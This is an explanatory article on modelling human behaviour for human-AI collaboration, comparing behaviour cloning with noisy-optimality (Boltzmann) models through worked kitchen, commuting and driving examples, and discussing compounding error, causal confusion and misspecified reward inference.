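# Modelling human behaviour for collaborative AI by imitation or by assuming noisy optimality

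## What a human model is for, and the two usual ways to build one

In research on AI systems that work with people, a human model is a function that gives the probability of each action a person might take in a given situation. Some also take the person's goal as an input, so their predictions for the same situation differ between a cook who wants soup quickly and one who wants a lot of it.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) lists three uses for a human model. The first is prediction. For example, a navigation system that can guess a driver's route can warn of a jam on a road the driver has not yet reached. The second is goal inference, which means finding the goals that would have made a person's past actions likely. The third is helping an AI system choose its own actions, because their results often depend on what the person does next. In practice these uses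 overlap. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an AI assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without showing it the house plan. In one case the assistant had built the walls too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest.

### The vocabulary, in a shared kitchen

A person and a robot sharing a kitchen can serve as an example to introduce the terms. The example comes from a simplified version of the game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter.

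The state is everything about the kitchen that affects what can happen next, including where each cook stands, what each one holds, and how many onions each pot contains. An action is a single move, such as stepping left or putting down an onion. A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. The reward function expresses the goal by giving states and actions numerical scores. In this kitchen, every soup served earns both cooks 20 points. The return is the sum of the rewards over a session, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A demonstration is a recording of the states a person encountered and the actions they took.

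In symbols, $\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in state $s$ when their goal is $\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that fix the reward function. The robot has a policy of its own, $\pi_R$. Laidlaw and colleagues write $J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$ for the return that the pair can expect together. The best response to a human model is the robot policy that makes this figure as large as possible:

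$$\pi_R^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_R} J(\pi_H, \pi_R)$$

A best response is defined relative to the robot's model of the person, so a robot can play one perfectly and still be a poor partner to the real person. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the person is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the robot faces a pot that still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to turn round and fetch the onion while the robot serves the soup. An observer would guess, however, that the person is about to pick up a dish. A robot that models the person as playing perfectly will head for a dish too, and the pot stays unfilled.

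### Why a wrong model costs more in cooperation

By 2019, AI systems trained mainly against copies of themselves had done very well against human experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues used two small game trees to explain why this success, achieved with a poor human model, does not carry over to shared tasks. In each game, the AI moves left or right, and then the person does.

The competitive game sets the person against the AI: whatever the AI gains, the person loses. The AI assumes a perfect opponent and therefore rates each of its own moves by the most damaging reply. It goes right, where that reply leaves it 3 points. The person then makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7. Luck has little to do with it. The 3 was the minimum over the person's replies, so any other reply had to pay the AI at least as much. (A better model of a fallible opponent might have earned more still, but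 the AI is safe without one.)

In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score, and the AI assumes the person will play perfectly. It rates each move by the score that the person's best reply would give, so it goes left, expecting 8. The person again makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game. This time the AI expected the highest score that any of the person's replies could give, so a mistake could only lower the score.

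The AI needed to estimate how likely the person was to give the good reply. Suppose that going right in the cooperative game were guaranteed to score 4 (an invented figure). If the person gives the good reply with probability $p$, going left scores $8p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 7p$ on average, which beats 4 only when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. An AI that assumes $p$ is 1 has no reason to make this comparison. The trees are a theoretical argument rather than evidence about people, but Carroll and colleagues also found the same pattern in Overcooked, though it was weaker with real players than with simulated ones.

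### Two ways to get the probabilities

One way is to record people and fit a policy to the recordings. This is imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats predicting the next action as ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the person's action as the correct answer. From $n$ recorded pairs of state and action, it selects

$$\hat{\pi}_H = \arg\min_{\pi} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

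The quantity on the right is the cross-entropy, the average negative log of the probability that the model gave to each action people took. A model that gave each of those actions a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a model that gave each a probability of 1 would score 0.

This formula does not depend on whether an action was sensible. If people in the recordings hesitate, or always walk the long way round the counter, a well-fitted model will do so too, even if the designer never anticipated it. The difficulty is getting the data, which should come from the setting where the model will be used. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a lengthy process of collecting, cleaning and feature engineering, and they warn that a policy learned in one environment may not transfer to another. A narrow task can need little data. For their Minecraft models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 episodes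 from five people. They also showed each player the target house as a transparent blueprint, so the goal was known for every recording, which is seldom true of recordings from ordinary life.

The other way begins with the goal and assumes that people choose roughly what is best for it:

$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \times \text{value of the option})}{\sum_{\text{all options}} \exp(\beta \times \text{value})}$$

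Noisy optimality, also called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. An option may be a single action or a whole course of action, and its value is its expected return. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If the only options are fetching an onion and fetching a dish, and the onion is worth one point more, the modelled person fetches the onion 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

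A model of this kind needs no recordings of people if the designer already knows the reward function. It does need a way to compute values, either by planning or by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. Laidlaw and colleagues made one of their Minecraft models by training a reinforcement-learning program to build houses, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied. This training method approximates the formula above.

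A reward-based model can predict behaviour in environments where nobody has been recorded. If the pots move to the other side of the kitchen, the values of actions change, and so do the predicted actions. Laidlaw and Dragan note that reward-based models therefore tend to transfer more easily to new environments, and sometimes need only the data from a single task while it is under way. These advantages depend on people being close to optimal and making only random, independent errors. Someone who takes the same detour to work every morning violates this assumption, because the error repeats.

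### Where the two approaches came from

The exponential formula comes from a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each option has a positive value, and the probability of choosing it is its value divided by the total value of all the options (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, 2014). Writing each value as an exponential gives the multinomial logit model of economics, which *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats as equivalent to Luce's rule. A person's choices also follow Luce's rule exactly if they add random noise from the bell-like Gumbel distribution to the value of each option and then choose the option with the highest total.

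The economist Gérard Debreu found the best-known weakness of Luce's rule in 1960. A traveller who does not care about the colour of a bus takes the train half the time when the alternative is a bus. If the options are instead the train, a red bus and a yellow bus, Luce's rule gives each a probability of one third, although the traveller will presumably still take the train about half the time. Gul and colleagues fix this by letting people choose among attributes first and then among options. If a human model uses the plain rule, however, its predictions depend on how the designer divides up the options.

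Luce's rule predicts choices from values. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked in the opposite direction. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and tried to find the reward function behind it. Their main difficulty was that too many reward functions fit. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything a person might do. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives, which turns the search into a linear program that a computer can solve efficiently.

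Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that requirement. They used GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers covering over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh, and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. The reward of a route was a weighted sum of its counts. Many probability distributions over routes have the same average counts as the drivers' routes. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference between routes beyond what matching those averages requires. In a road network, where a turn has a predictable result, this makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its reward. This is noisy optimality again, with whole routes as the options and β folded into the weights. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 79% of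 its distance with the driver's, against 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

The probability of each route depends on whether the model treats whole routes or single turns as the options. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. A modelled driver who chooses among whole routes takes each with probability one third, but one who chooses turn by turn takes the route with the different first turn half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

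Behaviour cloning also has a separate early history in driving. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, described a small neural network that turned images of the road into a steering direction. Its training images were simulated. They took hours to generate, and when the simulated roads curved less than the real one, the network failed on sharp bends. Pomerleau's later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used a human driver instead. As the person drove a van at about 4 miles per hour, the network learned to match their steering to the current camera image. After about five minutes, it could drive the van itself at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau immediately saw that, because a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, the data would contain no examples of how to get back there. He added them by shifting each image sideways in software, seven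 steps to the left and seven to the right, and correcting the steering to match.

Pomerleau built his network to replace the driver, but it becomes a human model when someone uses it to predict what a driver will do. Its 30 output units were already suited to this because they represented a spread of probability over steering directions.

### Why the choice matters for alignment

Aligning an AI system largely means giving it objectives that match what people want. People can rarely write down what they want as a reward function, so researchers have tried to infer it from their behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) place this inference at the centre of the alignment problem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Inferring goals from behaviour requires a model of how goals lead to behaviour, and any errors in that model carry over into the inferred goals.

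In a kitchen example with invented numbers, the person beside the finished soup wants either one bowl now or as many bowls as possible by the end of the evening, and the robot starts by treating the two as equally likely. The person picks up a dish. According to the robot's human model, someone who wants one bowl does this 90% of the time and someone who wants many does it 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "one bowl now" rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. But suppose people who want many bowls actually pick up a nearby dish 70% of the time, out of habit. The correct probability is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. More data does not correct the robot's error. After three such moves, the robot's estimate is 99%, while the correct model gives 68%.

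Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) produced errors of this sort. In one, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to take a better one into account. A robot that assumes noisy optimality can explain that walk only by inferring that the far reward is not much better than the near one. Across the simulations, the robot's inferences were far less accurate when it wrongly assumed noisy optimality than when it had the right model of the person's irrationality. A robot may also be wrong about which options the person had. In the extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the person's true goal ranks their choice last among the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot infers something close to the opposite of what they want.

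Imitation does not remove the problem. A cloned policy would predict the reach for the dish quite well, even when it is habitual. But unless the recordings also show what each person was trying to achieve, the model cannot separate habit from what the person wants. A robot has to use those wants to decide what to cook next.

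## Fitting a model by imitation, and the errors that follow

Some uses of a human model do not require distinguishing a person's habits from what they want. For example, a delivery robot in a corridor mostly needs to predict where people will step next. To build a model for this kind of use, a designer records people doing the task, chooses how to describe the state, fits a policy, runs it in simulation and fixes what goes wrong.

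### From recordings to a working model

If the AI will be a partner, the recordings it learns from need to show people interacting with a partner. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, had pairs of people control the speeds of a pedestrian and a car approaching the same crossing on a screen. They recorded both players' movements and key presses 20 times a second, and collected 3,456 games from 96 people.

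The state description has to include whatever people were responding to, which may be something they saw or experienced earlier. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, used 50 human demonstrations of each of 90 robot-arm tasks. They compared how well a network predicted each action from the current camera image and from earlier ones. The earlier image gave a better prediction at every delay below 18 steps, and the best delay was about 10. If these people had acted only on the current image, it would have predicted their actions at least as well as an older one. Reaction time is probably part of the explanation. Muni, Derman and colleagues, in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, object more generally that standard imitation methods assume people have no memory, whereas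 behavioural economics finds that people draw on past experience.

Fitting then means lowering the cross-entropy. Suppose the recordings contain ten visits to one state, in which a soup is ready and the cook stands beside the dishes. On seven visits the cook picks up a dish, and on three they fetch an onion. A model that gives the dish probability $p$ scores

$$-(0.7 \ln p + 0.3 \ln(1-p))$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.69, at $p = 0.7$ it is 0.61, and at $p = 0.9$ it is 0.76. The minimum lies at the observed frequency. The model with $p = 0.9$ is right about which action is likelier, but it does worse than the model with $p = 0.5$ because it gives each of the three onions a probability of only 0.1.

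This score covers only states that people reached. Those are mostly the states that matter if the AI only needs to predict a real person's next action, since the person keeps choosing where to go. But many uses, such as training an AI partner or planning several moves ahead, require the designer to roll the model out. A program draws an action from the model's probabilities, works out the new state, feeds that state back to the model and repeats. The states reached then depend on the model's actions rather than a person's.

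### Compounding error

Suppose the simulated cook takes one wrong step into a corner where no recorded cook ever stood. The model had no data from that corner to learn from, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too, and may take it even further from the recorded behaviour. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because of such compounding errors, the guarantee on an imitator's performance worsens with the square of the task's length.

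In their setting each move costs between 0 and 1, a session lasts $T$ moves, and the cloned policy departs from the demonstrator with average probability $\varepsilon$ on the states that the demonstrator visits. The clone's extra cost is then at most

$$T^2 \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 400$, the clone makes an average of 400 × 0.001 = 0.4 wrong moves per session along the demonstrator's path. In the worst case, each wrong move happens early and the clone never recovers, so it incurs a loss of 1 on nearly all 400 moves. The average loss per session is then about 0.4 × 400 = 160, out of a possible 400.

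If $\varepsilon$ is instead the error rate on the states the clone itself reaches, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra cost by $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong move can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the cost is the number of moves on which the clone and the person differ, $u$ is at most 1 and the bound is 0.4. Comparing 160 with 0.4 slightly overstates the second method's advantage, because an error rate of one in a thousand is harder to reach on the unusual states a clone gets into than on the common ones in the recordings.

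Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied how many demonstrations cloning requires. They found that the clone's shortfall in reward grows only in proportion to $T$ if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, one policy serves for every time step, and the designer fits by cross-entropy. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the clones did no worse on longer tasks once the researchers put rewards on a common scale, but the demonstrators were trained programs. Foster and colleagues also prove that when the demonstrator's actions vary randomly in the same state, as people's do, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though it can fall to linear where mistakes are easy to recover from.

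Errors can be worse when actions are continuous, as in steering and walking. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic clone can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. No method that learns such a clone from demonstrations alone avoids this problem. More elaborate policies can avoid it, including diffusion policies, which build an action by removing noise from a random starting point, and policies that commit to several actions at once. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. Lazzati and colleagues found that committing to several actions is often unnecessary, since choosing each action from an older image did as well or better on their 90 tasks.

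### Collecting data from the model's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2010 called dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The designer fits a policy to the recordings, runs it, and saves the states it reaches. The demonstrator supplies the action they would take in each of those states. The designer adds these state-action pairs to all the earlier data, refits, and repeats, keeping whichever policy does best on validation.

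Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn makes the kart fall. More laps from the human demonstrator did not improve the plain clone, because the laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In a Super Mario game, the plain clone often got stuck against obstacles. The planning program that supplied the demonstrations always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of what to do right beside one. Pomerleau's shifted camera images also supplied missing examples, but that method works only where the designer can calculate the right correction.

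DAgger needs new human input in every round because existing data don't include people's responses to states that only the clone has visited. Robotics can sometimes avoid collecting this input. *Aero-VPA* (2026), which describes a controller for agile flight, uses a planning program with extra information to label every state the controller visits. This doesn't work for a human model, because the planner gives a good action and the designer needs the action a person would take, good or bad. The designer therefore has to pause a simulated session where the clone has gone wrong and hand the controls to a person, who may be confused by the situation.

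### Why good recordings are not enough

Training an imitation agent only on the most successful sessions can make it perform worse. Yang and colleagues tested this with their crossing game. Each player began with 50 points and lost some by changing speed, and the first across earned 50 more. A collision reset both scores to zero and deducted 100 points from the car and 150 from the pedestrian. The researchers trained four small imitation agents: one on all the games, one on all the games without a collision, and two on successively better games. They then had the agents play 1,000 games in each pairing. The agent trained only on the best games scored lower than the other three. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the agent never having seen a recovery from failed coordination.

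None of the four did as well as an agent with explicit social norms. The researchers had compared good and bad games and identified three principles: make the outcome predictable early, let one side claim priority while the other yields, and let the side with the better position or speed go first. They wrote these into the instructions of a large language model, then trained a small network to copy the model's decisions fast enough for live play. With 24 new participants, the average combined score was 43% higher than when two people played each other, and nearly four times what the same language model achieved without the principles.

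The experiment by Yang and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that trajectory imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. The imitation agents played only against other programs, from starting positions more varied than those in the recordings. The winning agent was also trained by imitation, but of a language model instead of people. A faithful model of ordinary players should score about as well as they do, so scoring below an agent that beats them is little evidence of how well it predicts them. The study gives people building an AI partner good reason to look beyond cloning, but the useful result for modelling humans is the one about discarding failures.

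### Averaging over people with different habits

Suppose half the cooks always carry soup round the left of the counter and half always go right. A model given only the current state assigns each route a probability of 50%, which is the best possible fit from that information. Every real cook keeps to one side for ten soups in a row. A cook simulated with this model matches the population's split on each soup, but keeps to one side for all ten in only 2 of 1,024 equally likely sequences, or 0.2% of sessions. A model also given the cook's earlier routes could predict every route after the first with certainty, and would average a cross-entropy of 0.07 over the ten soups, down from 0.69.

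*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) adds a hidden variable between state and action, so that two simulated people in the same state can behave differently, each in a consistent way. In its system, MIMIC, a vision-language model receives eight recorded demonstrations at a time as short animations and writes phrases describing what distinguishes each from the others. A second network learns to generate numerical codes for such phrases from recent images. The policy, a diffusion model, takes in the state and the current code, which the system refreshes at set intervals. A designer can also request a particular style by typing a description.

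The comparison below covers two robot tasks demonstrated by people. The baseline is a plain clone that uses the same kind of diffusion policy. Behavioural entropy measures how varied the simulated behaviour is. State distance is the gap between simulated and recorded states, so lower is better.

| Task and measure | Plain clone | MIMIC, set for success | MIMIC, set for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
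| Aligning a box: success | 66% | 80% | 72% |
| Aligning a box: behavioural entropy | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Aligning a box: state distance | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stacking: success with two boxes | 49% | 61% | 53% |
| Stacking: state distance | 9.43 | 0.75 | 13.69 |

The state distances are the most relevant figures for a human model, but each comes from only five simulated runs. On the aligning task, the improvement is large at both settings. On stacking, the setting that produced more variety made the simulations less like the recordings than the plain clone's were. In Overcooked, MIMIC played with a human proxy, a learned stand-in for a person, and raised the team's score from 116 to 152 in a cramped kitchen and from 216 to 228 in a roomier layout. A higher score indicates skill more than similarity to human behaviour.

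It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from language. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced the phrases with random codes, the model did worse than full MIMIC but better than the plain clone.

### Treating people who learn as if they stood still

A new cook might use the wrong pot 50% of the time in the first ten minutes and 10% of the time in the last ten. If the state leaves out experience, a clone fitted to both periods uses the wrong pot 30% of the time throughout. An AI that trains with this clone will prepare for too few mistakes from beginners and too many from experienced cooks.

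Researchers sometimes remove learning from their data on purpose. Yang and colleagues changed players' partners from one game to the next and hid who was playing whom, so that nobody could build up a strategy against a particular opponent. This kept the games independent, which suited their question. But such games provide no evidence for modelling how a person changes after a week with the same robot.

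The state can include time on task or a record of earlier choices. This helps the model account for both learning and differences in habits, since a person's past shows how practised they are and what they tend to choose. But it also makes another error possible.

### Confusing causes with correlates

A behavioural clone learns to rely on whatever best predicts the demonstrator's action, which may be an effect of that action or of the one before it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for pedestrians. An identical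 network trained on images without the dashboard drives well.

A person's recent history plays the part of the brake light, because people usually go on doing what they were just doing. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier experiment with cloned drivers in the video game GTA V, one of which received the car's recent path and one of which did not:

| | With history | Without history |
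|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The version that better predicted the held-out recordings drove about half as far as the other and crashed nearly twice as often, so choosing between them by prediction accuracy would have meant choosing the worse driver.

De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the true causes by experiment. They train one network with its inputs switched on and off in random combinations, which with $n$ inputs covers $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They then either run the different versions to see which perform well, or ask the demonstrator about the states where the versions disagree most. They found that asking the demonstrator in this way took far fewer questions than DAgger. The first option suits a robot with a task to complete. Performing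 well is not the aim of a human model, so only the second option carries over.

These failures have persisted through several generations of networks. In *Aero-VPA*, the flight controller copied its last velocity command, and when the designers withheld that input, it relied on the measured velocity instead. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were paired with a white background. The robot used the background to choose how to pull and succeeded 44% of the time. After the researchers traced the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, it succeeded 84% of the time. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) surveys work on such shortcuts and still describes the proposed fixes as heuristic or specific to one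 environment.

A designer can test for the problem by changing a suspect input while holding the others fixed. If a simulated cook who has just stepped left keeps stepping left wherever the onions are, the model has probably learned to copy its previous action.

### Failing in new settings

An AI that acts on its model of a person changes that person's situation, possibly in ways the recordings never covered. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) tests this in a driving scenario. A robot car is in the middle lane, with trucks ahead in its own lane and the right lane, and a human driver behind. The robot gets the most reward by merging left in front of the human, which works only if the human slows down to make room.

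One robot used a neural network fitted directly to driving data. The other used a model in which the driver maximises a weighted sum of terms such as progress and distance from other cars, with the weights learned from data. The initial data for both models came from a driver alone on the road. These data contained no reactions to other cars, so the network predicted none, and its robot waited for the driver to pass. The reward-based model already included the driver's wish to avoid collisions, and its robot merged.

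Adding recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed was not enough to fix the network, because they contained only mild reactions. Letting the robot collect its own data, using a method similar to DAgger, also failed because the robot never tried to merge and so never recorded how the driver would respond. The network matched the reward-based model only when the researchers added data from a robot that was already using the best manoeuvre, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

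The drivers in this test were simulated, and in the first comparison the simulation matched the reward-based model's assumptions exactly. When the researchers gave the driver blind spots, short foresight or an aggressive streak, the reward-based robot still generally did better. But this was partly luck, because its wrong predictions happened to compensate for the planner looking only five steps ahead. Swamy and colleagues expect that with enough data of the right kind, the directly fitted model would usually win. Either way, the recordings must include people reacting to the kinds of things the AI will do.

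Another response is to fit one model to so many tasks that fewer settings are new. The largest attempt in psychology is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments written out as text, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the behaviour of people it had not been trained on better than existing cognitive models did. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, or moved to an entirely new domain.

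Critics have mainly attacked the idea that this makes Centaur a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that the same method would fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not it came from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts some participants' decisions well, but treats this as the performance of a system fine-tuned for the purpose. Engineers who want predictions can accept both objections, but the dispute over Centaur's generality matters more to them. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) explains that in a Centaur experiment, the model reads written instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far, then produces the next output. This format lets it follow a participant who is learning,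 but someone must first turn the task into text, which is easy for a choice between two gambles and awkward for two cooks moving at once.

Another limit is that the people in Centaur's data were mostly educated Westerners from industrialised countries, as Whalen reported in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. Binz told the same outlet that other researchers still needed to validate the model. Anyone using Centaur for a new group or kind of task should record a small sample of behaviour there and compare it with the model's predictions.

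### Saying nothing about goals

Fitting a reward function instead of a policy looks like a way to learn goals from the same recordings, but if the reward function is flexible enough, it amounts to imitation again. Take any cloned policy $\hat\pi$ and define the reward as

$$r(s,a) = \log \hat\pi(a \mid s)$$

Under noisy optimality with β equal to 1, a person who looks one step ahead picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(r(s,a))$, which equals $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$. These probabilities already sum to 1, so the predicted policy matches $\hat\pi$ exactly. The same holds over many steps in the maximum-entropy version of the assumption, where the value of a state is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its actions' values. With this reward, that sum is always 1, so every state has value 0 and the choice of action depends only on the immediate reward.

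Every policy, even a foolish one, is therefore noisily optimal for some reward function. In the state with the ready soup, the cook who picked up a dish on seven visits out of ten gets a reward of −0.36 for the dish and −1.20 for the onion. If picking up the dish was only a habit, the reward function represents it as a preference, and an AI that maximises this reward will help the cook keep it up. The reward function also has no values for kitchens missing from the recorded data, so it lacks the usual advantage of reward-based models in new settings.

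To learn anything beyond what the clone provides, the designer has to restrict the reward function. Swamy and colleagues gave their driver's reward function five terms: distance from other cars, distance from lane edges, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. This restriction let their model predict a reaction that was absent from its training data. But none of the terms covers a driver's dislike of having a car in their blind spot, so the model can account for that driver's caution only by adjusting the weights on the five terms it has.

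## Assuming noisy optimality, and the errors that follow

Assuming noisy optimality lets a modeller calculate a person's likely behaviour from a stated goal. Laidlaw and Dragan give an example simple enough to work out by hand, in which a person walks to work each day by one of three routes.

### From a goal to probabilities

Suppose route A takes 12 minutes, route B takes 10 and route C takes 15 (invented times). The designer takes five steps:

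1. State the reward. The person wants a short walk, so each minute costs one point.
2. List the options, which are A, B and C.
3. Compute their values: −12, −10 and −15.
4. Choose β, here 1.
5. Put the values into the exponential formula and read off the probabilities.

For route A this gives

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{-12}}{e^{-12} + e^{-10} + e^{-15}} \approx 0.12$$

The same sum gives about 88% for B and 1% for C (rounding takes the total to 101%).

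Listing every option is impossible in most tasks, because a city or a kitchen allows too many courses of action. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the list by working backwards from the destination. Each junction $s$ gets a number $Z(s)$, which adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from there. The destination's number is 1. If turn $a$ leads from $s$ to the junction $s'$ and earns reward $r(s,a)$ on the way, then

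$$Z(s) = \sum_a e^{\beta r(s,a)} Z(s') \qquad P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta r(s,a)} Z(s')}{Z(s)}$$

The probability of a turn is its share of the junction's total. Multiplying these shares along a route gives the same probability as a full list of routes would.

β is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward. The prediction depends only on differences in value, multiplied by β, so the odds of B over A are $e^{2\beta}$, or about 7 to 1 when β is 1. If the designer measured the walk in hours instead of minutes, β would have to be 60 to predict the same behaviour. A β that worked in one task therefore can't be assumed to work in another.

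With some observations, a designer can fit β. If A and B are the only routes open and the person takes B on three days out of four, then β is ln(3)/2, or about 0.55. Without observations, the choice is often one of convenience. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 in Overcooked because it was the noisiest setting at which the simulated cooks did not score close to zero. That criterion makes sure the model can play the game, but it has no connection with how reliably people play it. (A wrong β also distorts inferred goals. In gridworld simulations, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that guessing slightly too low did less harm than guessing too high.)

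### Noise in single moves and noise in whole plans

The designer must also decide where the noise enters. As the example of three equally good routes showed, modelling the choice turn by turn favours a route that shares its first turn with no other. Ziebart and colleagues add that the turn-by-turn model makes a different prediction for the journey home, even though the person and the streets are the same. If the other two routes share only their first stretch, all three begin with different turns on the way back, and the model gives each a probability of one third.

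The two versions also value a turn differently. The turn-by-turn model that Ziebart and colleagues tested values a turn by the best route that begins with it. In the whole-route model, every route that begins with the turn adds to its probability. Suppose a left turn leads to a single 10-minute route and a right turn leads to eight 12-minute routes. With β at 1, the turn-by-turn model gives the left turn a probability of 88%, and the whole-route model gives it 48%.

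The whole-route model fitted the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' behaviour better than the turn-by-turn model did. The two models' most likely routes were almost equally good, sharing 79% and 77% of their distance with the drivers' own, but the whole-route model typically gave the route a driver took about three times the probability that the turn-by-turn model did. Taxi drivers probably have a route in mind when they set off, so this result may not hold for a cook who reaches for the wrong pot, which is a mistake in a single move.

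When actions have random outcomes, weighting whole trajectories by their reward also overstates the probability of lucky outcomes, as if people could choose them. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for roads but less so for games of chance.

### A habit as a run of coincidences

Suppose the commuter takes route A four days in a row. Most observers would expect A on the fifth day, but the model still predicts B with 88% probability.

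To see why, treat the five days as one long trajectory and ignore discounting. Its value is the sum of the daily values, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_5) \propto e^{\beta (v(r_1) + \dots + v(r_5))} = e^{\beta v(r_1)} \times \dots \times e^{\beta v(r_5)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the route on day $i$ and $v$ is its value. Because each factor involves only one day, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of five separate daily probabilities. The forecast for day five is the probability of A four times and then B, divided by the probability of A four times:

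$$P(r_5 = B \mid A, A, A, A) = \frac{0.12^4 \times 0.88}{0.12^4} = 0.88$$

The four observed days cancel. Laidlaw and Dragan prove the general version, in which $h_t$ is the record of all states and actions before step $t$, and $\pi$ is the single policy that noisy optimality implies for a given reward function:

$$P(a_t \mid h_t, s_t) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Given the current state, past actions don't help predict the next action. This holds only if the designer knows the reward function and keeps it fixed. If the reward function can change, the four days on route A become evidence that the person likes something about that route, which may be just as wrong.

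This is the most serious error in the assumption. The model gives four days on route A a probability of about 1 in 5,000, and when those days happen anyway, it can represent them only as a run of coincidences.

Adjusting β does not help, because route A is slower than B and no positive β can make the slower route more likely. A's probability peaks at about 34%, when β is roughly 0.1 and the modelled commuter chooses almost at random. Adding recent history to the state can help a cloned model, but it does not help here because yesterday's route does not affect how long today's walk takes. The designer could add a reward for repeating yesterday's choice, but the model would then represent the habit as something the person wants.

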